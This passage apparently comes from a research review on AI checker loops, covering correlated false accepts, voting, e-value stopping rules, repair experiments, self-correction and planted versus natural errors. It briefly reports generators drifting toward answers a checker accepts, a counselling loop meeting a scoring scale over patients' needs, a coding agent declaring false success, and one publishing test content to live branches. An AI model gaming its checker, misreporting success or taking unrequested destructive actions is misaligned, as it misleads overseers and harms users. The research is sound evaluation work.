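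A constant τ is a harsh assumption, since some correct answers are surely easier to recognise than others. Han therefore uses a second Beta distribution to let the chance of passing vary among correct answers too. Correct answers that the checker tends to reject drop out early, so those that remain are increasingly likely to pass. Another check helps only if it passes a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones.

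In Han's example, half the answers start out wrong. A wrong answer's chance of passing a check follows the same distribution as before. A correct answer's chance follows a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4, so correct answers pass a first check two-thirds of the time on average.

| Checks passed | Share of delivered answers that are correct | Same share if checks were independent | Correct answers that have passed every check |
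|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 83.2% | 46% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 91.7% | 33% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 98.2% | 18% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 99.97% | 6% |
| 20 | 62.3% | nearly 100% | 1% |

The fifth check passes 75.0% of the correct answers that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones, so it slightly raises the share of passed answers that are correct. The sixth passes 76.5% of the correct answers and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it lowers that share. By then the loop has withheld more than four-fifths of the correct answers. Most of the benefit came from the first two checks, and an operator who cared about yield would have stopped well before the fifth.

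The long-run effect of adding checks depends on the answers that pass almost every time. More checks eventually help if near-certain passes are relatively more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, and eventually do harm if the reverse is true. In the Beta model, this comparison depends only on *v*, not on average pass rates, and a smaller *v* means more near-certain passes. Here *v* is 1.63 for wrong answers and 4 for correct ones, so enough checks would leave almost nothing but errors, even though the checker passes correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones.

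Han suggests that this reversal matters less in a loop that retries, since the generator can replace a wrongly rejected answer and only time is lost. But if the replacements are like the first answers, retrying leaves the delivered error rate unchanged. In Han's example, the share of correct answers would still be 62.3% after twenty checks.

Majority voting withholds fewer correct answers, but shared errors limit it too. Iyengar again gives each answer its own chance of passing a check. As the number of votes grows, an answer with a pass chance above one half becomes certain to pass, and one below it becomes certain to fail. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers pass a single check three times in four, and the rest pass one time in twenty. A large majority vote then raises the false-accept rate from 47% to 60%. Iyengar proves that *k* votes give a lower share of correct answers among those that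 pass than one vote does exactly when they multiply false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the others never do, voting doesn't change how many correct answers pass, and for a generator that is right 40% of the time the correct share falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer has a 60% chance of passing each check, a large vote passes all of them, and the correct share rises from 46% to 53% even though more errors get through.

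Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar compared a single call with a majority vote of nine, drawing each call at random from eight language models. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, the majority vote accepted 5% more wrong answers and 3% more correct ones, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, it accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. With 64 attempts per question, the loop solved 4.8 percentage points more questions.

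Averaging a checker's scores, like voting, cancels random errors but leaves shared bias in place. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging sixteen evaluations rather than using one raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Adding different models may not help much more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated checking, reports that nine leading judges count for about two independent votes.

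### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

An operator can estimate ρ without knowing the full distribution. In Han's procedure, the operator uses ground truth to identify a sample of the generator's wrong answers. The checker judges each answer twice, without using either judgement to make the other. The share of all verdicts that are passes estimates α, and the share of answers that pass both times estimates *m*₂. The operator then puts these two values into the formula for ρ.

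Suppose the sample holds 200 wrong answers. If 120 of the 400 verdicts are passes and 31 answers pass twice, then α = 0.3, *m*₂ = 0.155 and

$$\rho = \frac{0.155-0.09}{0.3\times 0.7}\approx 0.31.$$

If the checks were independent, about 18 answers would pass twice. A sample of 200 answers is enough to detect a strong correlation but not to measure it closely, because the estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.14. In a simulation with 4,000 wrong answers and a true ρ of 0.30, Han recovered 0.274 from two verdicts per answer and almost exactly the true value from three or more.

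The wrong answers used to measure a checker's errors have to come from the generator that the loop will use. A checker may easily catch errors that a researcher plants or takes from another model, yet miss the generator's own. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, as a fixed set of tests does, a second run catches nothing new because the errors of the two runs have a correlation of 1.

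Two verdicts per answer are not enough to tell whether there is a floor. As the table with 23 permanent errors shows, two distributions can have the same α and ρ, which determine everything that pairs of verdicts measure, and still lead to 4 surviving errors in one case and 23 in the other. In general, *R* verdicts per answer determine only the first *R* moments of the distribution, but the floor depends on its shape close to *x* = 1. Han simulated two cases, one in which 10% of the wrong answers passed every check and one in which the same share passed each check 97% of the time. With half of all answers wrong at the start, the share of correct answers cannot rise above 91% in the first case but can approach 100% in the second. An answer that passes 97% of the time has an 86% chance of passing five checks in a row, so the two cases looked nearly identical with five verdicts per answer. Its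 chance of passing fifty in a row is only 22%, and with fifty verdicts the estimated permanent blind spot was 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

A moderate number of verdicts can still give useful forecasts. Han fitted a Beta distribution to eight verdicts per answer and predicted that 95.4% of answers would be correct after five checks, while the odds law predicted 99.8%. The true figure was 95.3%. An operator could test this on a real loop by fitting the distribution to a few verdicts and comparing its predictions with later checks.

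The simple measurement of ρ is enough to decide which kind of check to add first. If ρ is close to zero, more checks of the same kind are worthwhile, at least for the first few. If ρ is large, it is better to add a checker that fails on different errors, such as one from another model family or one that runs the code instead of reading it.

### How far one shared factor can go

Han tested the method only on synthetic data generated by the model the method assumes. The simulations show that the estimators recover the right numbers when the model holds, but they provide no evidence that real checkers behave that way or that 0.3 is a typical correlation.

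The model also uses a single number, *x*, to represent everything the checks have in common. That is reasonable when one checker judges an answer repeatedly, but not when a language model is followed by a set of tests and then a human reviewer, because one can easily catch an error that another misses. A fuller model would give each wrong answer a separate chance of passing each kind of checker. Han leaves that to future work, even though the paper's main advice is to mix different kinds.

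Using a single distribution for all questions can also make forecasts inaccurate. Iyengar used pass rates pooled over all GPQA questions to forecast the gain from nine calls, and predicted 10.0 percentage points for 64 attempts, about twice the actual 4.8. The judges' accuracy depended on how hard the question was, which the pooled rates did not capture. A forecast that kept each question's answers and verdicts together gave 4.6 points. Iyengar's model already allowed for correlated verdicts on the same answer, so correcting for ρ was not enough to make the forecast accurate.

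These problems affect the exact numbers more than the direction of the effect. Repeated checks do worse than the odds law predicts whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, and this result doesn't depend on the Beta curve or a particular value of ρ.

### Generators that adapt to the checker

The analysis so far assumes that the wrong answers stay the same as checks are added. In a loop with repairs or informed retries, the generator can drift towards answers that the checker accepts, and α then rises from round to round.

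In the running example, suppose the generator is still wrong 20% of the time on the third attempt, but α has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. An answer accepted in that round is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 7.7% in the first round. Han's correlation cannot capture this increase because it assumes a fixed distribution of *x*, while the errors here shift in response to the verdicts.

Hegazy and colleagues give a rule for which answers a loop may accept and when it should stop, without modeling the drift. The rule keeps the share of false acceptances below a chosen target whatever the generator does with the feedback. It works with a checker that gives scores and replaces the usual fixed passing score with a test based on *e-values*.

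An e-value is a number, zero or larger, that measures the evidence for an answer and averages at most 1 when the answer is wrong. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet that the answer is correct, at odds that give the bettor no expected profit if it is wrong. Wrong answers therefore rarely get large e-values, and they get 20 or more at most one time in twenty.

The method sets up the bet using past errors from the same round. Suppose the fifth answer was wrong in 99 recorded runs. The method mixes the new fifth answer's score with those 99 scores and spreads one dollar over the 100 entries, staking more on scores that resemble those of correct answers. The e-value is 100 times the stake on the new answer, in dollars. If the new answer is wrong, its score is another draw from the same pool, so its stake averages one cent and its e-value averages 1. If it is correct and its score stands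 out, its stake might be 30 cents, which gives an e-value of 30. A poor estimate of what correct answers look like weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it.

Comparing answers within the same round accounts for the drift. If wrong answers tend to score well by round twenty, the past errors from that round score well too. A high score then stands out less and earns a smaller payout than it would have in round one.

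Each round is another chance to accept a wrong answer, so the method also divides its allowance for error among the rounds. With 50 rounds, an equal division and a target of 10%, a single answer needs an e-value of 500 to qualify on its own. The threshold is lower if several answers qualify together, for example 100 each for five answers. This rule is valid but very strict. In the example with 99 past errors, no e-value can exceed 100, so a single answer could never pass on its own. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to relax the threshold as far as they can while keeping the average share of false acceptances in those runs within the target, after allowing for the worst possible outcome in the new run.

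The method controls what statisticians call the false discovery rate, which differs from the delivered error rate because a run that accepts nothing counts as having no false acceptances. For a loop that stops at its first accepted answer, the false discovery rate is the share of all runs that end with a wrong answer. In the running example, one check gives 60 wrong answers in 1,000 questions, or 6%, while the delivered error rate is 7.7%. The gap can be much larger. If a loop just meets a 10% target but delivers an answer in only half its runs, 20% of the delivered answers are wrong.

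Hegazy and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem with deliberate drift. A generator moved a point around a plane towards places where the checker's score was high. The checker initially gave a bonus for being near the correct target, but over 50 rounds the bonus moved to a neighbouring wrong one. The method used 100 labelled runs to construct the e-values and 500 to relax the bar. The share of false acceptances averaged 8.2%, against a target rate of 10%. Without the relaxation, the share was far below 10%, so the rule was rejecting answers it could safely have accepted.

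In their second test, on protein design, two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, proposed protein structures over 30 rounds. Half of the proposals in each later round started from the previous round's winner. A fast structure-prediction program supplied the scores that guided the search, and AlphaFold 3, which is slower and more computationally demanding, served as ground truth. The fast program's scores rose quickly and then levelled off, which would be expected whether the designs were improving or just getting better at scoring well on that program. The share of false acceptances rose with the target the researchers set, and hardly changed whether the loop had to find one, five or ten acceptable designs.

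The method needs a lot of labelled data. Hegazy and colleagues tested each protein run using 299 other runs by the same generator, 199 for the e-values and 100 for the relaxation. Each of those runs needed a ground-truth label in all 30 rounds, which comes to almost 9,000 labels per generator. That much labelling is feasible when a slow program provides the ground truth, but much less so when each label takes an hour of an expert's time.

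The past and new runs must also come from the same process, so an operator who replaces the generator, changes the checker's instructions or moves to harder questions cannot rely on the old records. The method controls false acceptances by withholding answers, so it cannot remove a blind spot. If some wrong answers always score as well as the best correct ones, they set a floor on the rate of false acceptances, and a loop with a target below that floor can accept few answers.

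## Experiments that count errors after each round

The theories differ mainly about what happens after the first round. Errors may keep falling at the same rate, level off at the repair floor, or fall more and more slowly because of blind spots. Researchers have to score the answers after every round to tell these cases apart, because the final score alone could fit any of the three.

### Accuracy round by round

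In *SEPAL*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system from three teams, each with one generator and one checker. The generator answers, the checker adds brief comments, and the generator answers again, four times over. The teams never see each other's work. The system returns the answer that at least two teams agree on, or one fixed team's answer if all three differ. Ren and colleagues tested it with five open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering academic subjects, science, reasoning puzzles and reading comprehension.

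*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) detects sarcasm in social-media posts that combine a picture with a caption. The generator writes an analysis and a verdict, the checker comments on the analysis, and the generator writes a new analysis from scratch. The researchers trained both agents on labelled posts, rewarding the checker when its comments turned a wrong verdict into a right one and penalising it when they turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

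*MASRubric* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) puts the checker inside a team of agents that solve mathematics problems together. The checker inspects each message before other agents see it, then passes it on, returns it with comments, or withholds it if revisions keep failing.

In two further studies, the checker in the loop also measured the results. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) simulated counselling conversations, with one model as the person seeking help and another as the responder. The checker scored each conversation on a clinical scale for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The study counted the conversations that scored above a threshold and sent the others back for up to four rounds of revision. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit,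 2026), an agent edited photographs on instruction, for example by blurring the smallest object. A second copy of the same model compared the pictures before and after, and explained any failure to the agent, which had five attempts in all.

The table also includes the coding agents of Zhang and colleagues, whose experiment comes up in detail below.

| Study | Task and generator | Kind of round | Scored by | Correct or passing at the start and after each round (%) | Share of remaining errors removed in each round |
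|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Short-answer questions; five small open models | Repair | Ground truth (answer key) | 72.6, 75.9, 76.2, 76.3, 76.3 | 12%, 1.3%, 0.2%, 0.2% |
| Xu and colleagues (ProCrit) | Sarcasm in posts; Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Repair | Ground truth (human labels) | 82.5, 84.0, 84.1, 83.8, 84.1, 84.2 | 9%, 0.6%, −1.9%, 1.9%, 0.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Command-line tasks; seven coding models | Repair | Ground truth (benchmark's grader) | 56.8, 62.7, 65.6, then 66.1 after round four | 14%, 8%, then 1.5% over two rounds |
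| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics problems; two kinds of agent team | Repair or withholding of messages | Ground truth (answer key) | 51.2 to 52.7 and 50.9 to 53.7 over the whole loop | 3% and 6% over the whole loop |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated counselling; a small OpenAI model | Repair of failed conversations only | The loop's own checker | 69.0, 77.3, 83.9, 86.7, 87.8 | 27%, 29%, 17%, 9% |
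| Dixit | Photo editing; Gemini | Repair of failed edits only | The loop's own checker | 62, 70, 75, then 79 after round four | 21%, 17%, then 16% over two rounds |

In the row for Zhang and colleagues, the starting figure of 56.8% is the baseline for the review design that scored 62.7% after one round.

None of the loops removed the same share of errors in every round. In the three that have a ground-truth score for separate rounds, the first round removed 9% to 14% of the errors, compared with 34% in the running example, and by the third round the share was below 2%. The one reversal, a drop of 0.3 points in ProCrit's third round, is probably noise, since it amounts to about seven of the 2,409 posts in the test set.

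The two loops scored by their own checkers appear to improve more, and over more rounds. But in both, an answer that passes leaves the loop, so later rounds cannot spoil it, and a wrong answer that passes counts as a success. This alone can make the measured success rate rise. Suppose the checker passes 30% of wrong answers, as in the running example, and the generator replaces every rejected answer with another wrong one. Each round would still turn 30% of the remaining failures into passes, a larger share than in any round of either study.

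Kim and colleagues have outside evidence that revision improved the responses. Sixty mental health professionals rated responses without knowing which were revised, and scored the revised ones significantly higher on six of seven scales, including empathy and safety. A clinician on the research team also compared 48 responses before and after revision, and judged 30 better, 8 much the same and 10 worse. In some cases the revision replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which gives people less chance to talk about their own reasons for changing. The clinical scale favours reflecting on what someone has said over asking questions, and one round of revision raised the ratio of reflections to questions from 1.0 to 5.3. The comments may have led the responder to meet the scale's criteria more than the person's needs.

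The criteria also determine how many responses are sent back for revision. When Kim and colleagues told a checker to look only for safety, helpfulness and empathy, it sent back 0.4% of responses, while the one with the clinical scale sent back 33%. With the general instructions, the conversations hardly differed from those without a checker.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single revision captures most of the benefit. Their pass rates only partly support this. The first round brought 8.2 of the 18.8 points gained over four rounds, and the second removed a slightly larger share of the failures than the first. The fourth round added about three passing conversations out of 259.

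Dixit's figures are rougher. Dixit reports that the agent eventually corrected 25% to 33% of its initial failures, but a rise in its success rate from 62% to 79% implies about 45%. Later attempts added little, and the traces suggest this was because the agent often reworded its previous plan after a failure without changing what the plan did.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Ren and colleagues counted how many answers the loop repaired and how many it spoiled, so their results can be used to test the repair floor directly. For every 1,000 questions, the system starts with 274 wrong answers. The first round repairs 65 of them and spoils 32 of the 726 correct ones, so the repair rate is 24% and the spoiling rate 4.4%. If both rates stayed constant, the error rate would keep falling towards a floor of 15.6%.

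| Round | Error rate predicted from first-round rates | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| 1 | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 23.7% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 23.7% |

The loop stalled about eight points above the predicted floor, so it cannot have stopped because repairing and spoiling balanced out at constant rates. Compared with the first answers, the number of repaired answers rose only from 65 after one round to 78 after four, while the number of spoiled ones rose from 32 to 41. The additional spoiled answers cancelled about 70% of the later repairs (9 of 13). Even without them, the last three rounds would have fixed only 13 of the 241 remaining errors, whereas the first round fixed 65 of 274. The error rate levelled off mostly because the later rounds repaired so few answers, as expected if the remaining errors are mainly ones that the checker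 misses or the generator cannot fix.

These counts may miss some changes because they compare each round only with the start. For example, they don't show an answer that the generator corrected in round two and got wrong again in round three. Still, the net result is hard to reconcile with constant rates. Constant rates predicted self-correction well in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but with a separate checker, at least in this system, the first round's results don't predict the second's well.

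The averages also combine loops that behaved differently. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gain over the first answers grew from 5.7 points after one round to 6.9 after four. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 over the same rounds, so the later rounds did more harm than good.

ProCrit gives a clearer example of revision doing harm. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained it on Twitter posts. One round of revision raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 84.0% on a Twitter test set, but lowered it from 87.2% to 85.7% on Reddit posts.

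| | Twitter posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before revision | 422 of 2,409 | 129 of 1,004 |
| Extra sarcastic posts recognised | 43 | 9 |
| Extra sincere posts mistaken for sarcasm | 7 | 24 |
| Change in errors | −36 | +15 |

The net harm here comes mainly from new false alarms, though the lower initial error rate also makes net harm more likely. The net rise in false alarms was 0.6% of the sincere posts that the generator had already judged correctly on Twitter, and 4.7% on Reddit. The share of missed sarcastic posts that the revision recovered differed less, at about a third on Twitter and a quarter on Reddit. A loop tuned on one source of questions can therefore start to do harm on another, even if the generator is doing well there.

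### Revision without outside information

A checker's comments help only if they lead the generator to an answer it would not have reached by itself. The simplest way to test whether a loop needs a separate checker is to remove the checker and ask the generator to reconsider its own answer. In an early test of this kind, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

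Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, added a control that many such experiments lack. They compared letting a model see its first answer and decide whether to revise it with having the model simply answer the question again, because a model that answers twice will change some answers by chance. They repeated each comparison ten times with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

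On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, seeing the first answer made no significant difference for four of the five models and lowered Claude's accuracy from 82.9% to 80.9%. It made all five worse at guessing the star ratings of 908 film reviews, raising their mean squared error by 8% to 29%. It made little difference on 250 questions about the order of events. Tao and colleagues write that revision never brought a significant gain, but their results contain one exception, Claude's improvement from 53.0% to 54.8% on the order of events.

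Tao and colleagues also let GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revise up to five times on the mathematical questions, and almost all of any gain came from the first revision. A model shown another model's answer improved only once, and only if the other model was stronger. In a separate test, GPT-5.2's score fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after one revision. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the study but is already well behind current ones, so it is uncertain how far these results apply in late 2026.

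The failure is surprising at first sight, because the models did have some sense of where they had gone wrong. On the mathematical questions they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as correct ones. Dastidar's condition for useful repair shows why that may not be enough. Let *v* be the chance that the model changes an answer, with one value for wrong answers and another for correct ones, and let *q* be the chance that a changed wrong answer becomes correct. Changing a correct answer to a multiple-choice question always spoils it, so the condition becomes

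$$\frac{v_{\text{wrong}}}{v_{\text{correct}}} > \frac{1-e}{e\,q}.$$

When 20% of answers are wrong, there are four correct answers for every wrong one. If the model replaces a wrong answer by picking at random among the three other options, it picks the correct one a third of the time (*q* = 1/3). It must then be 12 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one to break even. A model that starts at 95% accuracy must be 57 times as likely.

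Tao and colleagues then told the models which of their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. This is in effect a perfect checker that makes no comments. All five models kept at least 97% of their correct answers and scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they revised unaided. But they corrected only 17% to 41% of the answers they had been told were wrong. Guessing among the other options would have corrected 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only half that share. Their new answers tended to stay close to the original mistake. So perfect detection can still leave most errors in place, at least when the checker doesn't explain what is wrong.

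Tao and colleagues suggest that a model's own first answer contains no new information about the correct one, so looking at it again cannot reduce the model's uncertainty. This explanation is incomplete, because human annotators in the same experiment had no outside information either, yet their average accuracy on the mathematical questions rose from 83% to 88% and their error on the film ratings fell by 18%. A mathematical question already determines its answer, so someone who thinks about it for longer may find it without new information. Whether a second attempt helps a model depends on what the model does with the extra computation, so the effect has to be measured for each model and task.

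The wording of the request also mattered. Tao and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with an earlier answer, which may invite disagreement. When they asked each model to change the answer only if it could identify a specific error, the models revised far less often and the damage on film ratings shrank, though it didn't disappear.

In ProCrit, Xu, Wu and colleagues kept the generator the same, so revising alone can be compared directly with revising with a checker. Without comments, a second attempt lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 79.0%, increasing errors by a fifth. With comments from a checker trained to imitate a larger model, the second attempt reached 82.9%. It reached 84.0% only after the checker was trained further on whether its comments led to correct verdicts. The answer key was not available during the test, but much of what made the comments useful came from labels the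 checker had seen in training.

Ren and colleagues' results fit this account less well. Their checkers start as copies of the generator's model, and they raised average accuracy by 3.4 points before any training. Training them added only 0.6 points. The untrained checkers may have helped because the instructions ask the generators for an extremely brief justification, so a comment and a second attempt give a small model reasoning time that it lacked on the first. Without a comparison that uses the same amount of computation, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from criticism and how much from extra reasoning.

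Wang and colleagues gave the checker outside information without needing an answer key at the time of use. They ran their agent teams on practice problems, used an answer key to find the failed runs, and had a model describe each kind of mistake and a test that would expose it. The checker then looks up the entries that fit the message in front of it. This raised average accuracy on nine sets of mathematics problems by 1.6 points for a team with a fixed structure and 2.8 points for one that chooses its structure as it goes. Letting the agents criticise their own messages raised accuracy by 0.1 points in the fixed team and lowered it by 2.0 points in the other. Most of the checker's benefit was on the harder sets, but the exact size of these gains is unreliable because two of the harder sets are so small that one extra correct solution adds more than three points.

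### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

Coding agents can run their programs and see the results, so an agent checking its own work has access to outside information that Tao and colleagues' models lacked. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of organising such checks. They tested seven coding models from 2026, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code, on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks. Automatic graders scored the results.

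In 13 of the designs, the agent checks its own work. It may get an instruction at the start, reminders as it works, or a message that reopens the task when it tries to finish. The other four designs add a separate checker, always the cheaper model Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Who checks, and when | Designs | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost relative to no added checking |
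|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, instructed at the start | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| The agent, reminded during the work | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| The agent, when it tries to finish | 8 | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | up to 1.76 |
| A separate checker, after the agent finishes | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

A single round of independent review removed between 13% and 23% of the initial failures, somewhat more than in the other loops scored against ground truth. The series in the round-by-round table uses the review design that gained least on Terminal-Bench.

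The best self-checking design rejects the work regardless of quality when the agent declares that it has finished, and tells the agent to continue. When the rejection came early enough to leave time for repairs, it added 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The rejection contains no information about the work, but it makes the agent go back and test. In another version of the design, agents took a further 12 to 19 steps after the rejection, depending on the model, and changed files in at least 86% of runs. When the system only asked them to inspect their changes, they took 4 to 6 steps and gained less than a point on either benchmark. So self-checking can work where the agent has tools that give it new information, but the rejection designs cost about 50% to 75% more than the baseline.

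On SWE-bench Verified, the best independent review design raised accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, compared with 6.2 for early rejection. That small lead depends on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained between 14 and 21 points from independent review, far more than any other model. Without Kimi-K2.7-Code, the four review designs would average gains of 1.9 to 4.8 points, and early rejection 6.7. The main reason to use independent review on that benchmark is therefore that it added at most 4% to the cost. On Terminal-Bench, it was also more accurate than early rejection.

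A second agent can catch errors that the first agent's tests miss. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and its version passed all the agent's own tests. The checker then tried a subtraction with a negative result. The Python program wrote a minus sign, which the original format leaves out, and this broke the layout of the record. Qwen3.7-Max reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the grader. In a comparable run without a checker, the agent declared success but failed.

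An agent can also ruin good work by rechecking it. When the system prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a web deployment, the model published test content to the live branches and left it there, and the run failed. The run without a recheck passed.

Zhang and colleagues also had human raters compare the results of 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game, without telling them which version had gone through extra checking. Each design's score was its wins minus its losses against a version with no added checking. Independent review scored 13 to 24 points, while the three self-checking designs in this test scored between −3 and +3. Checkers that saw only the agent's changes did better here than those that also saw how the agent had worked, the opposite of the result on Terminal-Bench.

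### Extra rounds and extra checkers

On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues extended independent review either by repeating the cycle of review and revision or by adding more checkers before a single revision.

| Setting | Accuracy | Average cost per run (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, one round | 62.7% | 47 |
| One checker, two rounds | 65.6% | 61 |
| One checker, four rounds | 66.1% | 77 |
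| Two checkers, one round | 64.4% | 60 |
| Four checkers, one round | 65.8% | 62 |

The best of these settings improved on a single review by about 3.5 points. The second round added 2.9 points for 14 cents, while the third and fourth together added half a point for 16 cents. Using four checkers at once gave almost the same accuracy as four rounds and cost 19% less. The checkers cost about 14 cents per run either way, and the saving came from the generator having to revise only once.

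Adding checkers instead of rounds may also help because a single revision gives the generator fewer chances to break something that works. In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues do not count correct answers that became wrong, so the figures cannot confirm this. The four checkers do appear to find problems that one misses, even in a single pass over the same work.

The benefit of a second round varies widely between models. It raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. The drop amounts to only about two runs and may be chance, but the difference between the two models is too large to dismiss. Qwen3.7-Max gained more from its second review than the average model gained from its first. An operator who stopped after one round because average gains level off would have missed that improvement.

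## Tests of how many known errors a single checker misses

Most of the loops in the round-by-round experiments stalled after a round or two. The scores don't show whether the checker missed the remaining errors or the generator failed to fix errors it had been told about. Researchers can separate the two by testing the checker alone on work they know is wrong. The fraction it accepts is a direct measure of the false-accept rate α. Measured rates range from 1% to more than half, and they depend heavily on where the errors came from.

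### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can create known errors by planting them, which means changing sound work so that it becomes wrong and recording the change. Planting takes little effort and needs no answer key, and the researchers know exactly what the checker should have found. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), for example, every test document contains five planted errors, each of a different type, so the researchers can compare how often a checker finds each type.

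Researchers can also collect natural errors by having a generator answer questions with known answers. The checker then judges those answers without seeing the answer key. This gives α for the errors that a loop with that generator would face, and the correct answers in the same sample give the true-accept rate τ. But the method only works where an answer key exists, so most of these tests use mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions. The key also doesn't show where the mistake is, so a checker that rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason still gets credit.

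False alarms are harder to count with planted errors, because supposedly sound work may contain unrecorded faults. *When Does a Second Model Help* counts any finding that doesn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if the checker has found a real fault. In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured how misleading this way of counting can be. They asked models to find mismatches between scientific papers and the code published with them, then examined 224 reported mismatches that were not on their list of known mismatches. Of these, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were real.

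### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

When a generator makes a mistake early in an answer, it usually writes the rest to be consistent with that mistake. But someone who plants an error changes only one place, so a checker can often find the error by noticing that two passages disagree.

Planted errors also tend to be less varied than real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared real students' faulty programs with imitations written by a language model. Wrong conditions made up 46% of the imitated errors, and boundary mistakes another 22%. The students' errors were more scattered, and 28% of them fit none of the named categories. Human annotators mistook 84% of the imitations for students' work, so errors that look natural individually can still be an unrepresentative sample.

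*SCICOQA* allows a more direct comparison because it contains both real and planted errors. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from bug reports and reproduction studies, and had GPT-5 plant another 543. The best recall (the share of errors found) was 46.7% on the real mismatches and 70.0% on the planted ones. That gap probably overstates the effect of planting. GPT-5 achieved the 70.0% on errors it had written itself, and did unusually well on them. The hardest kind of mismatch, in which the code does something important that the paper leaves out, was also more common in the real set (about a third) than in the planted one (less than a quarter).

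The models that found more planted mismatches also found more real ones, with a correlation of 0.94. Tests with planted errors can therefore rank checkers reliably, even if they overstate how much each one catches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych recommend using the set of real mismatches to judge absolute performance.

Planting the right kinds of error may not be enough to close the gap. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted errors covered nearly all the kinds of mistake the models made naturally, but training on them failed to teach the models to correct themselves. That experiment concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about tests of checkers.

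Natural errors are not always harder to catch than planted ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on invented references like those that language models insert into scientific papers. Invented references from real papers usually had several defects, such as the wrong authors and a nonexistent journal, while those the researchers made by altering genuine references rarely had more than one defect. A checker has more chances to notice a reference with several defects.

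### Errors in research papers

Models did poorly in early tests on real errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, a benchmark of errors in published scientific papers. They searched retraction notes and PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, and kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that a reader could find in the paper itself. SPOT contains 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields, ranging from faulty proofs to duplicated images. Each model read a whole paper and listed every error it found, with its location.

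The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. The next best found about 10%. A single run of o3 had an 18.4% chance of finding a given error, and four runs together had a 37.8% chance. If every error had been equally easy to find and the runs independent, four runs would have had a 56% chance. Some errors were evidently much harder for o3 to find than others, and in Han's model this kind of difference makes repeated checks lose their value.

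The low recall is more certain than the low precision (the share of reports that are correct). Son and colleagues counted every report of an error outside the list of known errors as false, because their case studies suggested that real but unlisted errors were very unlikely. But Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that most of the unlisted reports they examined were correct, though these came from newer models on a different task.

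A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported tests on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. Google's tool, which uses the same model but divides the paper into parts and spends more computation on the harder ones, found 26 of them (89.7%). In one paper, Gemini's single reading led it to accept a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

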